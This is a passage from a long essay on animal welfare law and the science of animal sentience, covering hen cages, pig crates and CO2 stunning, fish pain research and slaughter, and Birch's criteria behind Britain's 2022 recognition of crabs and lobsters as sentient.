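The Commission does seem to intend to revise its rules. In July 2026 it announced new rules for hens and meat chickens by the end of the year and for pigs by July 2027, but it gave no dates for rabbits, calves, ducks, geese and quail. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy noted that the Commission's 2027 work programme, published in November, left out the promised revisions. According to FarmingUK, officials expect to present the hen proposal on 9 December 2026. The leaked version would require new and refurbished buildings to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect and would give existing cage farms twelve years. If the law takes effect in 2028, the last cages would go in 2040, 31 years after the treaty article came into force.

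Britain may be quicker. It has proposed phasing out enriched cages by January 2032, and the big supermarkets had already promised to stop selling shell eggs from caged hens by the end of 2025.

### Crates and gas for pigs

Sows have gained some room as well. Britain banned the sow stall, a narrow crate for pregnant sows, in 1999, and the EU has restricted it since 2013. The farrowing crate is still legal. Farmers keep a sow in one from about five days before she gives birth until they wean the piglets at about four weeks. In the EU, more than 90% of sows give birth in crates, according to a campaigner quoted in Økologisk Nu. In Britain, half the breeding herd gives birth outdoors without crates, and about 92% of indoor units use them, which implies that about 46% of British sows are put in crates. The animal charity RSPCA's *Government boosts animal welfare but we all have to play our part*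 (2025) puts the figure at 60%.

The farrowing crate stops the sow from crushing her piglets, a defence that the hen's cage lacks. In England's strategy, the government promises only to "explore" alternatives with the industry and then consult on a transition. One alternative would still confine the sow for the few days around the birth.

Most British slaughterhouses still stun pigs with carbon dioxide, although researchers showed more than thirty years ago that pigs find it strongly aversive and mind argon much less. Carbon dioxide is cheap and knocks out pigs in groups, but it forms an acid on wet surfaces such as the lining of the nose and makes the animals feel that they are suffocating. They gasp and try to escape for around 30 seconds before they start to lose consciousness, according to the Humane Slaughter Association's *HSA welcomes UK Government consultation on ban to end CO₂ stunning*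 (2026). About 90% of British pigs die this way, some 10 million a year. In 2003 the government's own advisers asked for its use to end within five years.

On 26 October 2026, the government opened a consultation on banning the use of carbon dioxide to stun pigs. Defra's *Consultation on Carbon Dioxide Stunning of Pigs* calls the evidence that the gas causes significant pain and distress "well known". Officials estimate that switching would cost about 87p per pig, or a tenth of a penny per sausage, and are considering a transition of two or three years.

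No one in this dispute thinks the probability that pigs feel the gas is close to zero. The question is therefore whether preventing half a minute of suffocation is worth 87p, and for 23 years after the advisers' recommendation, saving the money took priority.

Indifference is only part of the reason. Defra also mentions that a farmer who improves welfare bears the whole cost and may not recover it from customers. If only one slaughterhouse switched to argon, its pork would cost more than its rivals' pork, so even a conscientious owner might wait for a law that made them all switch. A superintelligence without competitors would not have that excuse, but no government could force it to treat humans better.

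### Proposition 12

In November 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans shops in the state from selling eggs, pork or veal from animals kept in less space than it requires. Hens must be cage-free, and a breeding sow must have at least 24 square feet, compared with about 14 in a standard American sow stall. The law applies wherever the animal was raised, including in the other states that supply nearly all of California's pork.

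Pork producers argued that California was dictating to farmers in every other state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected their case by five votes to four. The justices had to decide a question about trade between states. The producers disputed whether the new standards were better for sows, but nobody disputed that sows can suffer. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture later estimated that California prices for the pork cuts covered by the rule rose about 20% in the first months of full enforcement, in early 2024. California has kept the rule, even though that increase is far larger than the one the EU expects its residents to pay for eggs.

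The challenges have continued. The Supreme Court declined to hear a second pork case in June 2025. In July the federal government sued California over its egg rules, which it blamed for high prices, and members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to stop states from setting conditions for farms in other states. When bird flu pushed egg prices to a record in early 2025, Nevada's legislature suspended the state's own cage-free law for 120 days.

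### The trout experiments

In 2003 it was still respectable to doubt that fish feel anything, because they have no facial expressions, don't cry out, and have small, simple brains compared with mammals. That year Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle published *Do Fishes Have Nociceptors?*, the study that did most to change the debate.

A nociceptor is a nerve ending that responds to damage or to something about to cause it. Having nociceptors doesn't prove that an animal feels pain, since people pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel the burn. But an animal without them would be unlikely to feel pain from injury, and nobody had shown that bony fish had them. The researchers anaesthetised rainbow trout, recorded from the nerve that serves the face, and applied pressure, heat and weak acid to the skin. They found 58 receptors on the head, 22 of which behaved like mammalian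 nociceptors.

They then injected bee venom into the lips of some conscious trout and dilute acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, into the lips of others. As controls, a third group got harmless salt water and a fourth was only handled. Venom and acid made the trout breathe much faster than the controls. These fish also took about three hours to start feeding again, whereas the controls took about 80 minutes. Some of them rocked from side to side on the bottom of the tank, and the fish injected with acid rubbed their lips against the gravel and the walls.

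A reflex is over in a moment, so rubbing a sore place for an hour or more doesn't look like one. Sneddon tested this further by giving morphine to trout injected with acid, and they rocked and rubbed much less. In another experiment, the three researchers put a tower of Lego bricks into the tank. Trout normally keep away from unfamiliar objects, but the ones with acid in their lips hardly avoided the tower, as if they couldn't attend to it. Morphine restored much of their usual caution.

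None of this settles whether fish feel pain. Morphine can dampen nerve signals that involve no feeling. The groups were small, and even the fish injected with salt water stopped eating for more than an hour. When Newby and Stevens (2008) injected trout with stronger acid, they saw no rocking or rubbing, and the fish soon ate again. Sneddon replied that acid that strong may destroy the nociceptors, which would reduce what the fish could feel.

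Later work strengthened the case that fish feel pain. Zebrafish prefer a tank with plants and gravel to a bare one. Sneddon found that zebrafish injected with acid moved to the bare tank if its water contained a painkiller, while uninjured fish didn't. Leaving a preferred tank to get relief is hard to explain as a reflex.

### Brian Key's case against fish pain

The Australian neuroscientist Brian Key thinks that no such behaviour shows that fish feel pain. *Why Fish Do Not Feel Pain* (2016) argues from anatomy, on the premise that what nervous tissue can do depends on how it is built. In humans, Key argues, feeling pain depends on the cortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain, since damage there can change or abolish pain and electrical stimulation there can produce it. He attributes this to the cortex's dense local circuits, which amplify and combine signals, and its long-range connections,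 which let distant regions share them. Fish have no cortex, and Key finds neither feature in the parts of their brain that might stand in for it, so he concludes that they cannot feel pain.

The journal *Animal Sentience* published dozens of replies to Key, most of them critical. Many argued that different brain structures can evolve to do the same job. Fish, for example, lack the visual cortex that humans need to see, but they see using another part of the brain. Key can answer that fish react to light but have no experience of seeing. That answer is consistent, but it extends the claim that fish feel no pain to a claim that they experience nothing at all, and we can check that only against human brains.

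Birds are a problem for Key as well. They don't have a layered cortex like a mammal's, and hardly anyone now thinks a hen feels nothing when a farmer trims her beak. The human evidence doesn't fully support him either, since one well-studied patient had lost most of the cortical areas that researchers usually connect with the unpleasantness of pain and still felt it. The biologist Helmut Segner pointed to babies, as More and Bentham had before him. Into the 1980s some surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they thought the infant brain was too immature for pain.

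Key responded that the burden of proof lay with those who claim fish feel pain. He compared fish pain to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's teapot, an imaginary teapot orbiting the sun that nobody can disprove and nobody should believe in. Descartes had assigned the burden of proof about animals in much the same way. This is a reasonable default in science, but as a guide to action it ignores the stakes, since being wrong about the teapot hurts nobody. Someone who thought Key was 90% likely to be right would still have to take into account a 10% chance that fish feel pain.

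Most researchers in the field think his chances are much lower than that. In 2024 a large group of scientists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, agreeing that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates, including fish. Doubt remains, but officials no longer use it as a reason to leave fish out of animal welfare policy. England's strategy includes plans for fish slaughter, with no debate over whether fish feel pain.

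### Counting fish

Governments record slaughtered pigs by number but caught fish by weight. In *Estimating Global Numbers of Fishes Caught from the Wild Annually from 2000 to 2019* (2024), Alison Mood and Phil Brooke divided the tonnage of each species that countries report to the United Nations by the likely weight of one fish, which they took from published catch and market weights. A tonne of two-kilogram cod is 500 fish, while a tonne of 20-gram anchoveta, a small South American anchovy, is 50,000.

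People catch an estimated 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year. The range is wide because nobody knows the average weights exactly, and small species dominate the total, with anchoveta making up 28%. The reported catch averaged 77 million tonnes a year, so the estimate implies that the average fish weighs 35 to 70 grams, which is believable when so much of the catch is anchovy and sardine. The estimate leaves out illegal fishing and the fish that crews throw back dead, so the true number is probably higher.

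Mood, Brooke and two colleagues used the same method to estimate that 124 billion farmed fish were killed for food in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. That is nine times as many as in 1990, and probably more than all the birds and mammals that farmers kill, though the low end of the range is slightly below the total for birds and mammals. The estimate doesn't include fish that died before slaughter.

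Fish farming grew fastest while scientists were becoming convinced that fish feel pain. The growth had other causes, but the evidence of pain did not slow it.

### How fish die

Most wild fish suffocate in air, bleed to death or are processed alive. Some stay conscious for hours, according to Fishcount's *Policy roadmap outlines path to humane slaughter for wild caught fish*, which summarises a Humane Slaughter Association study. Electrical and mechanical stunners exist, but fishing crews rarely use them because of the cost, the practical difficulties and the lack of any legal requirement.

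Stunning a fish well is also hard. *Killing Farmed Fishes Humanely Remains An Unsolved Problem* (Cant, 2026) reports a review that found significant welfare problems with every method for farmed fish, including stressful handling and fish that wake up before they die. A law that only required "stunning" could leave many fish conscious during slaughter.

The EU's general duty to spare animals avoidable pain at slaughter covers farmed fish, but its detailed rules for mammals and birds don't. The Commission considered rules for fish in 2018 and decided that voluntary measures could be enough. Compassion in World Farming complains in *Tell them* that the hen and pig reforms leave fish out again. The Commission did promise in October 2026 to develop its rules on the welfare of farmed aquatic animals. Animal Equality UK (2022) lists Norway, Germany and the Netherlands among the countries with much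 stronger protection for fish than Britain. Norway requires fish to be stunned and has banned the use of carbon dioxide to stun them. Mood, Brooke and their colleagues found that fewer than 1% of farmed fish worldwide have any legal protection at slaughter written specifically for fish.

Doubt about whether fish are sentient doesn't easily explain this, because American law treats poultry the same way. The federal Humane Methods of Slaughter Act requires stunning for pigs and cattle, with an exception for religious slaughter, but the Department of Agriculture doesn't apply it to fish or poultry. The United States kills more than nine billion chickens a year, so they, like laboratory mice, would be the most expensive animals to include.

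### England's plan for farmed fish

British law has the same gap as EU law. The government promised in its December 2025 strategy to legislate humane slaughter requirements for farmed fish, subject to consultation. It also promised to seek advice on how farms treat fish before slaughter and to provide guidance against boiling lobsters alive.

Progress since then has been slow. When asked for a timetable in January 2026, the minister Angela Eagle said that further details would follow "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, *Fish Farming*, 2026). In November the Animal Welfare Committee (2026), which advises the government, still listed its study of farmed fish before slaughter as under way. The advocacy newsletter *Thirty Years to Decide How Fish Should Die* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026) complains that there was no draft law by late October, and adds that nobody routinely inspects fish slaughter in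 England and Wales. In Scotland, where most British farmed fish are salmon, inspections began in February 2022 (The Ferret, *Inspections at fish slaughterhouses now mandatory*).

The government does not seem to have been waiting for science. The Fish Site notes that its advisers recommended detailed slaughter rules for fish in 1996 and 2014, and they returned to the subject in the Animal Welfare Committee's *Update to the 2014 FAWC Opinion on the welfare of farmed fish* (2023). The first recommendation came seven years before the trout experiments. The advisers were willing to recommend rules while fish sentience was still in doubt, but the government did not act even after most of that doubt had gone.

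The Humane Slaughter Association's *Humane Slaughter of wild caught fish* describes stunning as the norm on British fish farms, although no law specifically requires it, and as very rare at sea. Farms adopted stunning partly out of concern for the fish, expressed through welfare labels such as RSPCA Assured, and partly for money, because a fish that dies without a struggle has better flesh.

Farmed salmon are more likely to be stunned than wild mackerel because stunning them is more practical, not because anyone believes they feel more. A salmon weighs several kilograms, sells for a good price and reaches the stunner in an orderly line, while a trawler may land tens of thousands of small fish in one haul. A 20-gram anchoveta earns the boat less than one US cent, so the crew would lose money on every fish if stunning cost a cent each.

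## Crabs and lobsters under Britain's sentience law

In 2022 the British Parliament passed a law that recognises crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient. The scientists advising ministers said that nobody could prove these animals feel anything, but recommended protecting them anyway. Ministers had been slow to protect fish, but they acted for crabs without waiting for proof. This is probably the clearest case of a government taking a precaution while the facts were in doubt.

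Britain had done something similar in 1993, when it extended its law on animal experiments to the common octopus. The chairman of the committee advising ministers wrote that the evidence was "insufficient to conclude with any certainty" that octopuses and their relatives feel pain, but stressed the importance of giving the octopus the benefit of the doubt.

### The eight criteria

Defra commissioned a team at the London School of Economics (LSE), led by Jonathan Birch, to advise it on cephalopods and decapods. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies. They couldn't look for a human-like brain, as Brian Key did with fish, because the ancestors of crabs and humans parted more than 500 million years ago. Like Key's critics, they thought that a very different brain might do the same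 job. So they relied partly on behaviour, and asked eight things about each group of animals:

1. Does it have nociceptors, the nerve endings that respond to damage?
2. Does its brain have regions that combine information from different senses?
3. Do nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions?
4. Do painkillers, anaesthetics or anti-anxiety drugs, or the body's own equivalents, change its response to harm in the way one would expect if they eased pain or distress?
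5. Does it weigh harm against reward, flexibly enough to suggest that it compares the two on a common scale?
6. Does it protect an injury flexibly, for example by guarding or rubbing the part of the body that is hurt?
7. Does it learn to associate harm with something neutral, or learn new ways to avoid harm? Just getting used to a stimulus, or becoming jumpier, doesn't count.
8. Does it value painkillers when injured, for example by giving itself a dose or by going where it can get one?

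The list updates one from 1991 that a working party on medical ethics designed for vertebrates. One criterion on the older list was whether an animal's response to harm was "functionally similar" to a human's, which a reflex could satisfy. Birch and colleagues consider none of their own criteria conclusive. They give little weight to the first, having nociceptors, because an animal that feels nothing could easily have them, but they find the eighth compelling on its own. Lynne Sneddon's injured zebrafish met the eighth criterion when they left their preferred tank to reach a painkiller.

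The team graded its confidence that the animals meet each criterion. "Very high" means that the team had no reasonable doubt, "high" that it was convinced but some doubt remained, and "medium" that it had concerns about the reliability of the studies. "Low" and "very low" mean that there is little or no good evidence either way, so an animal that nobody has studied gets a low grade even though there is no evidence that it fails the criterion.

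The team then counted how many criteria each group of animals meets with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight count as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong, three or four as substantial, and two as some evidence. With one or none, sentience is unknown, or unlikely if good studies have shown the other signs to be absent. The team recommended that the law treat animals that meet five or more as sentient, and thought it might be reasonable to include those that meet three or four, for example if they have better-studied relatives. To show that the scale is neither too strict nor too lax, the team pointed out that laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria and that jellyfish would not convincingly meet any. The grades describe the strength of the evidence and are not probabilities, so meeting five of the eight criteria doesn't mean there is a 62.5% chance that crabs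 are sentient.

### A crab, criterion by criterion

True crabs, the group that includes shore crabs and the edible crab but not hermit crabs, show how this works.

Nobody has recorded a nociceptor firing in a crab. Two studies of crayfish antennae found no consistent response to strong acid or alkali and an ambiguous one to hot water. But insects, close relatives of crabs, have nociceptors. Blue crabs also produce versions of proteins that other animals use to detect damage, including one called "painless" because fruit flies without it don't avoid harmful heat. On this indirect evidence, the team had high confidence that crabs meet the first criterion, having nociceptors. It had very high confidence in the second, having brain regions that integrate information, because crabs have well-developed hemiellipsoid bodies, which combine information from several senses and play a part in memory.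 It had low confidence in the third, a connection between the two. Nerves from other sense organs reach these brain regions, so nerves from nociceptors probably do too, but nobody has traced them.

The work on drugs comes largely from Hector Maldonado's laboratory in Buenos Aires. A crab given an electric shock raises itself on its legs and extends its claws. Morphine reduced this response, and naloxone, a drug that blocks morphine, restored it. Morphine may have eased something unpleasant, or it may just have made the crabs sluggish. Maldonado's group looked for a general loss of movement and found none, but shore crabs given morphine in a Belfast laboratory went limp. In another species, an antidepressant removed the usual preference for dark places over light ones. Birch and colleagues had very high confidence that crabs meet the fourth criterion, while conceding that the morphine results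 fit both explanations. The criterion asks only for effects consistent with relief, so very high confidence that crabs meet it falls far short of very high confidence that they feel pain.

The best evidence of trade-offs comes from hermit crabs. Robert Elwood's group in Belfast found that they left a preferred type of shell at an average of 17.7 volts and a less preferred type at 15.0 volts. The result only just reached statistical significance, and would not have under the more usual form of the test. The two shells also differ in shape, so one may have delivered a stronger shock at the same voltage. The review team had medium confidence that hermit crabs meet this criterion and low confidence that true crabs do.

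The evidence that crabs protect their injuries is much better, and the team had very high confidence that they do. When researchers injected an irritant into one claw of a shore crab, it rubbed that claw with the other, and as it walked it put the uninjured claw to the ground about four times as often. Edible crabs that had a claw removed by a person touched the wound more than crabs that had shed a claw themselves, and some shuddered as they touched it.

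Birch and colleagues had high confidence that crabs learn from harm. In one of Maldonado's experiments, crabs that had received shocks in a light chamber were slower to enter it a day later than crabs that had received the same shocks in a dark one. Since both groups had been through the same stress, stress alone can't explain the difference. Elwood's group later trained shore crabs with two shelters, one of which gave shocks, and then let them choose. Of 66 crabs, 36 went to the safe shelter and 30 to the other, which is what guessing might produce. Birch and colleagues discount this result because the task was hard. That seems fair, but it also means that success on an easier task wouldn't be evidence of much sophistication.

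Nobody has tested whether an injured crab will seek out a painkiller, so true crabs meet five criteria, the minimum for strong evidence. A reader who thinks the team was too generous about morphine, or about nociceptors that nobody has observed functioning, would count four.

### Lobsters, shrimps and the animals nobody has studied

The other groups came out like this:

| Animals | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
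|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Squid | 4 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Some |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Unknown |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown |

Lobsters get most of the public attention, but the evidence for sentience is stronger in crabs. Lobsters meet three of the criteria, and the evidence for one of these comes mainly from crayfish. Crayfish exposed to a stressful electric field avoid the lit arms of a maze and have more serotonin in their brains. When given a common anti-anxiety drug, they explore the lit arms again. The first of these experiments used 267 animals, a large number for this field, and later ones found the same pattern.

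Birch and colleagues still recommended that British welfare law treat every cephalopod and decapod as sentient. They argued that the law already protects all vertebrates based on studies of a few species, such as the laboratory rat, and that every low grade came from a lack of research. They were not confident that any group had failed a criterion.

The argument is weakest for penaeid shrimps, which include most farmed shrimps. The team's journal version, *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (2022), calls the case for them weaker. Three years after the review, Birch classed their suborder as a priority for research, one step below the animals he thinks warrant precautions now. British law is therefore more cautious about these shrimps than Birch is, although he inspired it.

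### Birch's wider framework

That later classification comes from Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), which turns the review's approach into general rules for any being whose sentience is in doubt, including unresponsive patients, fetuses and AI systems. Birch begins with Kate Bainbridge, who fell ill at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed that she was unconscious and didn't explain her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she said that having her airway suctioned had been frightening and painful.

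Birch proposes that policymakers ask whether a being is a sentience candidate, rather than whether it is sentient, which they may never find out. A being is a candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify what might harm the being and design precautions. A being that doesn't qualify, but might with more research, is an investigation priority if human activity affects it in ways that could call for precautions.

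The first of three principles is that people should avoid causing gratuitous suffering, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. The second is that it is reckless or negligent to put a sentience candidate at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate. The third is that people should decide what is proportionate through informed, democratic and inclusive processes, and revisit the question periodically and when important new evidence emerges.

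Being a candidate therefore doesn't entitle a crab to any particular treatment. It entitles the crab to have its treatment considered, and most of the practical work falls to proportionality. Birch offers four tests for a proposed precaution, which he calls the PARC tests after their initials. Live boiling is a convenient example:

- *Permissibility in principle* asks whether the precaution would itself violate a value that people are not willing to compromise. Telling cooks how to kill a crab hardly does.
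- *Adequacy* asks whether it would reduce the risk enough. A rule that cooks must chill crabs before boiling them might fail, if chilled crabs can still feel.
- *Reasonable necessity* asks whether it goes further than it needs to. A ban on eating crab would prevent boiling, but so would a rule that cooks kill the crab first, at far less cost to everyone else.
- *Consistency* asks whether it fits with how people handle similar risks. Nobody may boil a live hen.

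Birch thinks it would be proportionate to ban boiling crabs and lobsters without stunning them first, but he offers this only as a proposal for public debate. He would like citizens' panels to apply the tests. Scientists can say whether sentience is a realistic possibility, but they have no special authority over how much a society should give up to protect animals that may be sentient.

Everyone on the public panel that makes the decision belongs to the dominant species, a weakness that matters for the comparison with AI. An informed, inclusive panel whose members like eating crab could decide that the precautions are too burdensome. Birch's framework stops people from ignoring the risk or leaving it unresolved indefinitely, but it doesn't guarantee that they will do much about it. Compared with the arithmetic in the first section, the framework makes it harder for people to avoid taking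 precautions by quietly lowering the probability of sentience, but they can still argue about how much weight to give the harm and the gain.

### Sebo's probability threshold

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, and Robert Long argue in their 2023 paper *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* that people owe at least some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. For the sake of argument, they set the threshold at one in a thousand. Most people already think this way about other dangers. For example, a driver with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone on the way home would have a good reason to take a taxi.

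Someone who is 99% sure that crabs feel nothing still gives them a one in a hundred chance of being sentient, which is ten times Sebo's threshold of one in a thousand. Penaeid shrimps would almost certainly meet that threshold too, so under Sebo's approach, people should consider their interests now, while Birch would first want more research.

Passing the threshold doesn't entitle a being to equal treatment. In an earlier paper, *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018), Sebo seriously considered multiplying a being's value by the probability that it is sentient, much as the arithmetic in the first section does. A modest gain could then outweigh harm to animals with a one in a thousand chance of being sentient, unless very many of them were affected.

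The drawback is that nobody knows how to measure the probability. A cook who doesn't want to change could put it at one in ten thousand, and no experiment would prove the cook wrong. Under Birch's approach, the same cook would have to explain away particular studies, such as those in which crabs nurse an injured claw. But Birch's "realistic possibility" is also a threshold, though it has no number, and experiments can't settle disagreements about where it lies either.

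### Objections to the framework

The same team published an update to the review in 2025, *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*. In it, Browning, Burn and colleagues describe the evidence as incomplete and acknowledge that scientists still disagree about how to interpret it.

One objection is that Birch and colleagues' criteria are too easy to meet. The biologists Georgia Mason and Michelle Lavery proposed checking any test for sentience against things that most people believe feel nothing: spinal cords cut off from the brain, plants and single-celled organisms, unconscious people, and mammals and birds whose higher brain has been removed or disconnected. Unconscious people meet the first four criteria. Rats without a working higher brain protect their injuries flexibly, and cats without one show simple associative learning.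 So each of the five criteria that true crabs meet is also met, at least in a basic form, by something that probably isn't conscious.

Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues reply in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework for animal sentience* (2025) that Mason and Lavery's check is suited to finding proof, and that a standard strict enough to pass it would miss animals that do suffer. In the review, "strong evidence" means evidence strong enough to justify some precaution, and nobody has claimed that meeting five criteria makes sentience more likely than not. This is a good answer, but it means that the 2022 law shows how a government will respond to the possibility of sentience, and that ministers who describe crabs as "capable of experiencing pain" are claiming more than the review established.

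Fischer and colleagues also defend the threshold of five with a historical argument. They calculate that when Congress extended the Animal Welfare Act to birds in 1970, the published evidence would have met only three of the eight criteria. If Congress was right to protect birds on such thin evidence, it is hard to call five criteria too few. One possible objection is that people had other reasons to believe that birds are sentient, but Fischer and colleagues point out that behaviourism still dominated much of psychology then, and that many people thought consciousness required language or a mammal's cortex.

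The precedent is weaker than it looks because the Act excluded birds used in farming and research, which are most of the birds Americans keep, and the Department of Agriculture had no rules for any birds until 2023. It shows that legislators considered three criteria enough to justify a precaution that cost almost nothing.

Because precautions take money and effort, Fischer and colleagues also want to refine the framework so that it picks out fewer animals that feel nothing. The checklist could be refined because it gives having nociceptors the same weight as seeking out painkillers. Birch and colleagues recognised this in their review but decided that numerical weights would be arbitrary. Fischer and colleagues expect refinements to change which precautions an animal warrants, but seldom whether it warrants any. They are mainly concerned with insects, some of which meet more of the criteria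 than crabs do. For crabs, their conclusion suggests that the remaining debate should be about what the rules require.

The journal *Animal Sentience* has published more than twenty commentaries on Birch's book, which he summarised there in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025). In one of them, *Walking the Tightrope* (2026), the philosopher Farhan Lakhany argues that Birch can't both stay neutral between theories of consciousness and guide action, as he promises to do. Birch counts biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, among the positions a reasonable person can hold. But he excludes plants and single-celled organisms from his sentience candidates because the evidence he requires is missing, and a biopsychist thinks that evidence is irrelevant. Lakhany argues that if Birch takes biopsychism seriously, every living thing becomes a sentience candidate and the label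 no longer helps anyone decide what to do, but if he insists on scientific evidence, he is no longer neutral.

The second half of Birch's definition partly answers the objection. Even if grass is conscious, nobody knows what would make its life better or worse, so nobody could design a precaution for it. Birch can therefore leave grass off the list without denying that it feels. Lakhany could respond that judging what harms a living thing already requires a theory of what feeling involves, and I doubt that complete neutrality is possible. Crabs are candidates whether all life qualifies or only scientific evidence counts. The objection has more force for stranger beings, because whoever chooses what kind of evidence counts largely determines whether they are candidates.

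### What the 2022 Act requires

The government's bill originally covered only vertebrates, and campaigners wanted it to include decapods and cephalopods. Eurogroup for Animals' *UK Sentience Bill passes final stages to recognise decapod and cephalopod sentience* mentions a petition with almost 60,000 signatures and an open letter whose signatories included the British Veterinary Association. LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* reported on 19 November 2021 that ministers had agreed to include both groups following the review. The government said at the time that the change would not directly affect shellfish catching or restaurants.

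The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* defines "animal" as any vertebrate other than a human, any cephalopod and any decapod, and lets ministers add other invertebrates. According to FAO's summary, the Act sets up an Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on whether the government is paying "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm animals' welfare. If it does report, a minister must put a response before Parliament, but the response can be that nothing will change. The Act imposes no duties on anyone who catches, sells or cooks a crab, and creates no offence of mistreating one.

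The sentience law's recognition of decapods and cephalopods does not carry over to the Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main law against cruelty in England and Wales, which covers only vertebrates. Ministers may extend the 2006 Act to other animals if scientific evidence satisfies them that those animals can feel pain or suffer, and Birch and colleagues advised that decapods and cephalopods had met this standard. Ministers accepted that advice for the sentience law, which binds only ministers, but have not extended the 2006 Act, which applies to the public. Crustacean Compassion objects that "recognition isn't protection" in *Join the #PodSquad*, a campaign page for the 2006 Act's twentieth anniversary. Even an extension would not protect these animals during the normal course of fishing, which the 2006 Act exempts.

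The law on animal experiments also still leaves out decapods, as PETA UK's *Tell the Government to Close the Loophole* points out, although it covers octopuses. The 2022 Act treats octopuses and decapods alike, and the review found no dramatic difference between the evidence of sentience in cephalopods and in decapods.

Two older sets of rules do cover crabs. An order from 2006 forbids transporting any animal, including invertebrates, in a way that causes unnecessary suffering. The regulations on killing animals, which date from 2015 in England, make it an offence to cause an animal "avoidable pain, distress or suffering" when killing it. The killing regulations have mattered more for live boiling than the sentience law has.

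### Live boiling

Birch and colleagues advised the government to ban boiling decapods alive wherever a more humane method is available, unless the animal has first been effectively stunned. They gave the same advice about heating the water slowly, pulling animals apart alive and drowning them in fresh water. They preferred spiking for crabs, because a crab's nervous system is concentrated in two places and a cook can destroy it with two thrusts. A lobster's nervous system runs the length of its body, so they preferred splitting the animal lengthwise. A purpose-built electrical device can also kill either one. They called stunning followed by boiling "better than nothing", since stunning weakens the nervous system's response to boiling water without abolishing it.

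Nothing happened for four years, until the Animal Law Foundation, a legal charity, argued to Defra that live boiling was already illegal. It reasoned that if a crab can suffer, and a cook could have killed it quickly, the suffering is avoidable and the existing regulations on killing forbid it. The foundation made clear it would go to court if necessary, according to Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025).

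On 22 December 2025, in its strategy for England, Defra promised to publish guidance on lawful ways of killing decapods, "including by clarifying that live boiling is not an acceptable killing method". It also promised to gather more evidence about how live decapods and cephalopods move from boat to kitchen, and how to protect decapods' welfare on the way, because, it said, "gaps remain in our understanding" of that journey. Officials no longer express doubt about whether crabs suffer, but now give uncertainty about the supply chain as the reason to wait before doing more.

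Press reports overstated the promise. The Independent's *Boiling live lobsters to be banned in animal rights reforms* announced a ban, and FoodNavigator's *Why live boiling crustaceans is set to be banned in the UK* (2026) gave 2030 as its date. *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans*, in the trade magazine The Staff Canteen, more accurately reported that there was no new law, no timetable and, so far, no guidance. Plant Based News' *Will The UK Finally Ban Boiling Crabs Alive For Food?* warned that a ban was not guaranteed and that nobody had explained how officials would enforce one. Local councils, which enforce the rules on killing, would have to find out what happens in restaurant kitchens.

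The public would probably support them. Restaurant Online cites a YouGov poll in which almost 80% of people thought it unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive *if they experience pain*. FoodNavigator reports that 65% oppose live boiling, without that condition. The difference may be due to doubt about whether the animals feel anything, or only to the wording of the questions, but most people object either way.

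In July 2026 the Animal Law Foundation and other groups made the same argument in a letter to the newly elected government of Wales, which has its own almost identical regulations. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) summarises the letter. The groups pointed out that a competent person can split a lobster in no more than ten seconds, while boiling can take several minutes. They asked ministers only to issue guidance confirming the groups' reading of the existing law.

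Seven months after the promise, the letter still describes England's guidance as a future commitment. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Defra had issued it. The Animal Sentience Committee, which the 2022 Act created, "warmly welcomes" the strategy in its official response, *Animal welfare strategy for England 2025* (2026), and says it will consider specific proposals as they develop.

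The delay is hard to blame on cost. According to the Shellfish Association of Great Britain's *Crustacean Welfare* (2026), all the major British processors already stun or kill crustaceans electrically before cooking them, and the main supermarkets stopped selling live ones years ago. The guidance would mainly affect fishmongers, restaurants and caterers. The association worries about these businesses and complains that Defra had settled the main aims before consulting the industry, but it has negotiated discounts on stunning equipment for its members and helped write voluntary welfare codes. It expects the guidance to rule out chilling and freezing conscious animals as well, although FoodNavigator lists cooling among the humane alternatives.

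The association also expects the guidance to cover only larger crustaceans killed on land, leaving out prawns and shrimps. If so, the smallest and most numerous animals will again get the least protection, as mice, chickens and anchoveta do. There is less evidence that shrimps are sentient, which is a scientific reason to treat them differently. But the 2022 Act makes no such distinction, and spiking thousands of prawns one at a time would be very expensive, so officials would probably have left them out whatever the evidence showed.

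The review's recommendation on declawing is a better test of whether recognition has changed anything. Some fishermen twist the claws off crabs and throw the animals back alive. Britain banned this in 1986, long before anyone had compiled the evidence on crab sentience, but the ban lapsed in 2000 when a European regulation overrode it. Birch and colleagues had high confidence that declawing causes suffering and called a new ban an effective way to improve decapods' welfare. Britain has since left the European Union and recognised crabs as sentient, but the actions on decapods in Defra's strategy don't include any on declawing.

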